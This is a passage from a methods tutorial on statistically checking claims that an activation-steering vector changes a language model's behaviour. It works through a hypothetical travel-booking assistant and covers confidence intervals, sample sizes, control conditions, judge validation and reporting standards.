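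With p₁ = 0.31, p₂ = 0.34 and n = 200, this gives 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.0468, or about −6 to +12 points. The data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a useful gain.

This formula relies on a normal approximation that can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Combining a Wilson interval for each share gives −6.1 to +12.1 points, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters much more when a model gets every item right or wrong, because the simple formula then gives an interval of zero width for that model's accuracy.

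To detect a true gain of δ with 80% power, meaning that the test finds it four times out of five, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Detecting a rise from 31% to 41% with 80% power takes 7.84 × 0.4558 / 0.01 ≈ 357 answers per condition, or about 360. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a reference table, gives 358 for comparing 30% with 40%. With 200 answers per condition, the experiment would miss a true gain of 10 points nearly half the time.

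Both calculations treat the two conditions as independent samples, although they share the same requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead, because easy questions tend to be easy in both conditions. Suppose steering changed 26 bookings to the cheapest trip and 20 away from it. The standard error of the paired difference is then

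√(26 + 20 − 6²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.034

and the interval narrows to about −4 to +10 points. If a similar share of bookings changed in a new experiment, about 170 requests would be enough to detect a gain of 10 points. This saving depends on how many bookings change, so 360 is a safer number to plan for. Generating several answers to each request also helps. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

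Near-copies of a request widen the interval instead. If the 200 requests were ten paraphrases of each of 20 originals, and answers to the same original had a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 54 independent requests. The unpaired interval would then widen to roughly −15 to +21 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for them by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

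### Reading the table

Without steering, the assistant books the cheapest trip 31% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected from picking at random among four trips. It books the first trip in 96 of the 200 cases.

With steering, the assistant still books the first trip in 90 cases. A typical steered answer begins "For the cheapest option on your budget" and then books the $420 package. Even a confirmed rise to 34% would be weak evidence that the assistant follows the user's goal, because an assistant that avoided the first trip and picked at random among the other three would reach 33%.

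The word-only baseline raises the concept score by 1.0, compared with 1.1 for steering, and leaves the bookings almost unchanged. So the judge would have given nearly the same score to a method that only inserts goal words.

The random vectors hardly change anything, which rules out general disturbance as the source of the higher word count and concept score. Random vectors can have larger effects, as *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found when it tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, along with 320 random directions. It scaled each direction to change the model's output probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. On average, the random directions produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, random vectors changed no answers. This may be because the two papers scaled their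 vectors differently and because *SteerCheck* measured a continuous logit margin, which can shift without changing the final answer. The random vectors in the travel experiment could also have caused a shift that the word count and concept score don't detect.

Blocking the goal words lowers the steered concept score to 0.5. Unsteered answers with the same block score 0.3, so the vector adds only 0.2 when those words are blocked. These unsteered answers book the cheapest trip 31% of the time. The vector from crossed pairs also adds 0.2 to the unsteered score. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of each difference is about 0.07. The remaining 0.2 is therefore probably not just noise, but it could come from synonyms missing from the list.

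The table supports the claim that, at the tested layer and strength, the vector makes the assistant use words about low prices much more often, and that those words are enough to explain most of the rise in the concept score. The experiment found no clear change in bookings, but a gain of around 10 points is still possible.

It would be wrong to conclude that the vector has no effect on bookings. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction about their own negative result, which they call a failure to establish the effect rather than evidence that there is none. To show that steering changes bookings by less than 5 points in either direction, the auditor would have to set that limit in advance and collect about 1,500 answers per condition. (This assumes independent samples, no true difference, 80% power and a 5% error rate for each limit.)

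### Two changed cells

Suppose the original steering vector and the vector from crossed pairs had both led to many more correct bookings, while everything else in the table stayed the same.

| Condition | Answers with goal words | Concept score | Cheapest trip, original data | Cheapest trip, changed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steered | 71% | 1.5 | 34% | **62%** |
| Word-only baseline | 70% | 1.4 | 32% | 32% |
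| Vector from crossed pairs | 24% | 0.6 | 33% | **60%** |

The deciding comparison is between steering and the word-only baseline in the last column. Both use goal words equally often, but steering leads to 30 percentage points more correct bookings, with an unpaired 95% interval of about 21 to 39, so inserting the words can't explain the gain. Random picking among the trips after the first can't explain it either, because it would give only 33% correct bookings.

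The crossed vector shows that the gain doesn't depend on the unequal wording of the original pairs. Only 24% of its answers contain a goal word, but 60% book the cheapest trip, so at least 36% of all its answers book that trip without using a goal word.

The concept scores are the same in both versions of the data, so they could not have shown whether a vector changes bookings or only words. The crossed vector would also score far below the original, although the two lead to almost the same number of correct bookings.

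Steering with the goal words blocked leads to only 33% correct bookings, which still doesn't fit the other results. Either the original vector works partly through those words, or blocking them stopped the assistant from writing out the price comparison it uses to choose. The gentler block described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

The changed data show that the vector makes the assistant book the cheapest trip when the user asks for it. They don't show that the vector makes the assistant follow the user's goal, because the assistant might now book the cheapest trip for everyone. The auditor therefore needs a second set of requests from users who want something else, such as the shortest trip. On these requests, the vector should increase bookings of the shortest trip if it makes the assistant follow the user's goal, and bookings of the cheapest trip if it makes the assistant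 favor low prices.

Luo and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they tested whether their vector made models favour correct facts over a user's opinion. Across two models and two scores, steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This suggests the vector often made the models disagree with the user whether the user was right or wrong.

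If steering passes this test, its practical value also depends on how it compares with a plain instruction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling shopping agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. For GPT-4.1, the price coefficient went from −1.6 to −9.2. A product's position in the list still affected the agents' choices, so steering might help with that.

### The order of checks by cost

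The cheapest checks come first because they can make later ones unnecessary. The numbers for the judge checks are also invented.

| Check | Extra work | Result in the original experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the booking as well as the text | None, if the task already has a booking function | 31% to 34% |
| Compare word frequencies in the pairs and read the promoted tokens | A few minutes of computing | Goal words 55 points more common on one side |
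| Test the judge on planted answers | 100 edited answers and 100 judge calls | Credit for 44 of 50 empty mentions |
| Hide the goal words in existing answers and judge them again | 400 judge calls | Steered score falls from 1.5 to 0.6 |
| Add the word-only baseline, random vectors and blocking | 200 answers per condition, plus tuning the bias | Words explain most of the concept score |
| Extract a vector from crossed pairs | 300 rewritten pairs and 200 answers | Most of the gain in the concept score disappears |
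| Use requests with a different goal | A new test set for every condition | Not needed without a clear change in bookings |
| Ask people to rate the answers | Several days | Not needed, since the log records the bookings |

For a claim about bookings, the first check shows that there is little effect to explain. The auditor could then skip the other controls and run a larger test of the steered and unsteered assistant instead. Testing both on 360 new requests would take 720 answers, fewer than the 1,200 in the main table. It is better to fix the number of requests in advance and use new ones than to keep adding answers until the difference becomes significant, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely.

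For a claim about the content of the answers, the judge needs checking early. Luo and colleagues required their judge to reach a macro-F1 of at least 0.80, where macro-F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. The judge reached only 0.562, so they treated the results that depended on it as descriptive.

### Working from published outputs

A reviewer often has only the published answers and scores. For the travel assistant, the reviewer can count the goal words, hide them and run the judge again. They can also insert goal words into the unsteered answers without changing the bookings. If these edited answers score about 1.4, the published concept score is not evidence of anything beyond the presence of those words.

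If the outputs include the bookings, the reviewer can compare steered answers that contain goal words with those that don't. Suppose 48 of the 142 steered answers with goal words book the cheapest trip, and 20 of the 58 without them do. Both shares are about 34%, so the words and the bookings seem unrelated. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison, because the requests in the two groups may differ in difficulty.

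If the outputs contain only text, the reviewer can note which trip each answer describes as booked but cannot confirm that the assistant booked it. If a paper gives only percentages and sample sizes, the reviewer can calculate the unpaired interval but needs the result for each request to calculate the paired one.

If the researchers did not run a condition such as the word-only baseline or the crossed vector, the reviewer cannot work out its results from the published outputs. The reviewer can ask the researchers to run the missing conditions, or run them independently if the model and vector are public. If the researchers only let the reviewer query the steered model, the reviewer can still send it requests with different goals. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* notes that its transfer test needs no access to a model's weights.

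If none of these options is available, the reviewer can still ask for a narrower claim. The original data would support saying that steering increases references to low prices.

### What a paper should report

- The exact claim, and whether it concerns mention, expression or behaviour.
- All contrast pairs, with the word frequencies on each side.
- The layer, strength and scaling of the vector, and which items and score the researchers used to choose them.
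- The results of every control, including failed and abandoned runs, which Luo and colleagues also kept.
- The number of requests, related groups of requests and answers per request in each condition.
- How often the model made each possible choice before and after steering, including no choice. In the travel example, this shows that the assistant still booked the first trip in 90 cases.
- The judge's prompt, how often it gave each rating, and its rate of false credit on planted answers.
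- The paired difference for the main outcome, with its 95% interval and the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect.
- Every output, with the logged action next to the text.
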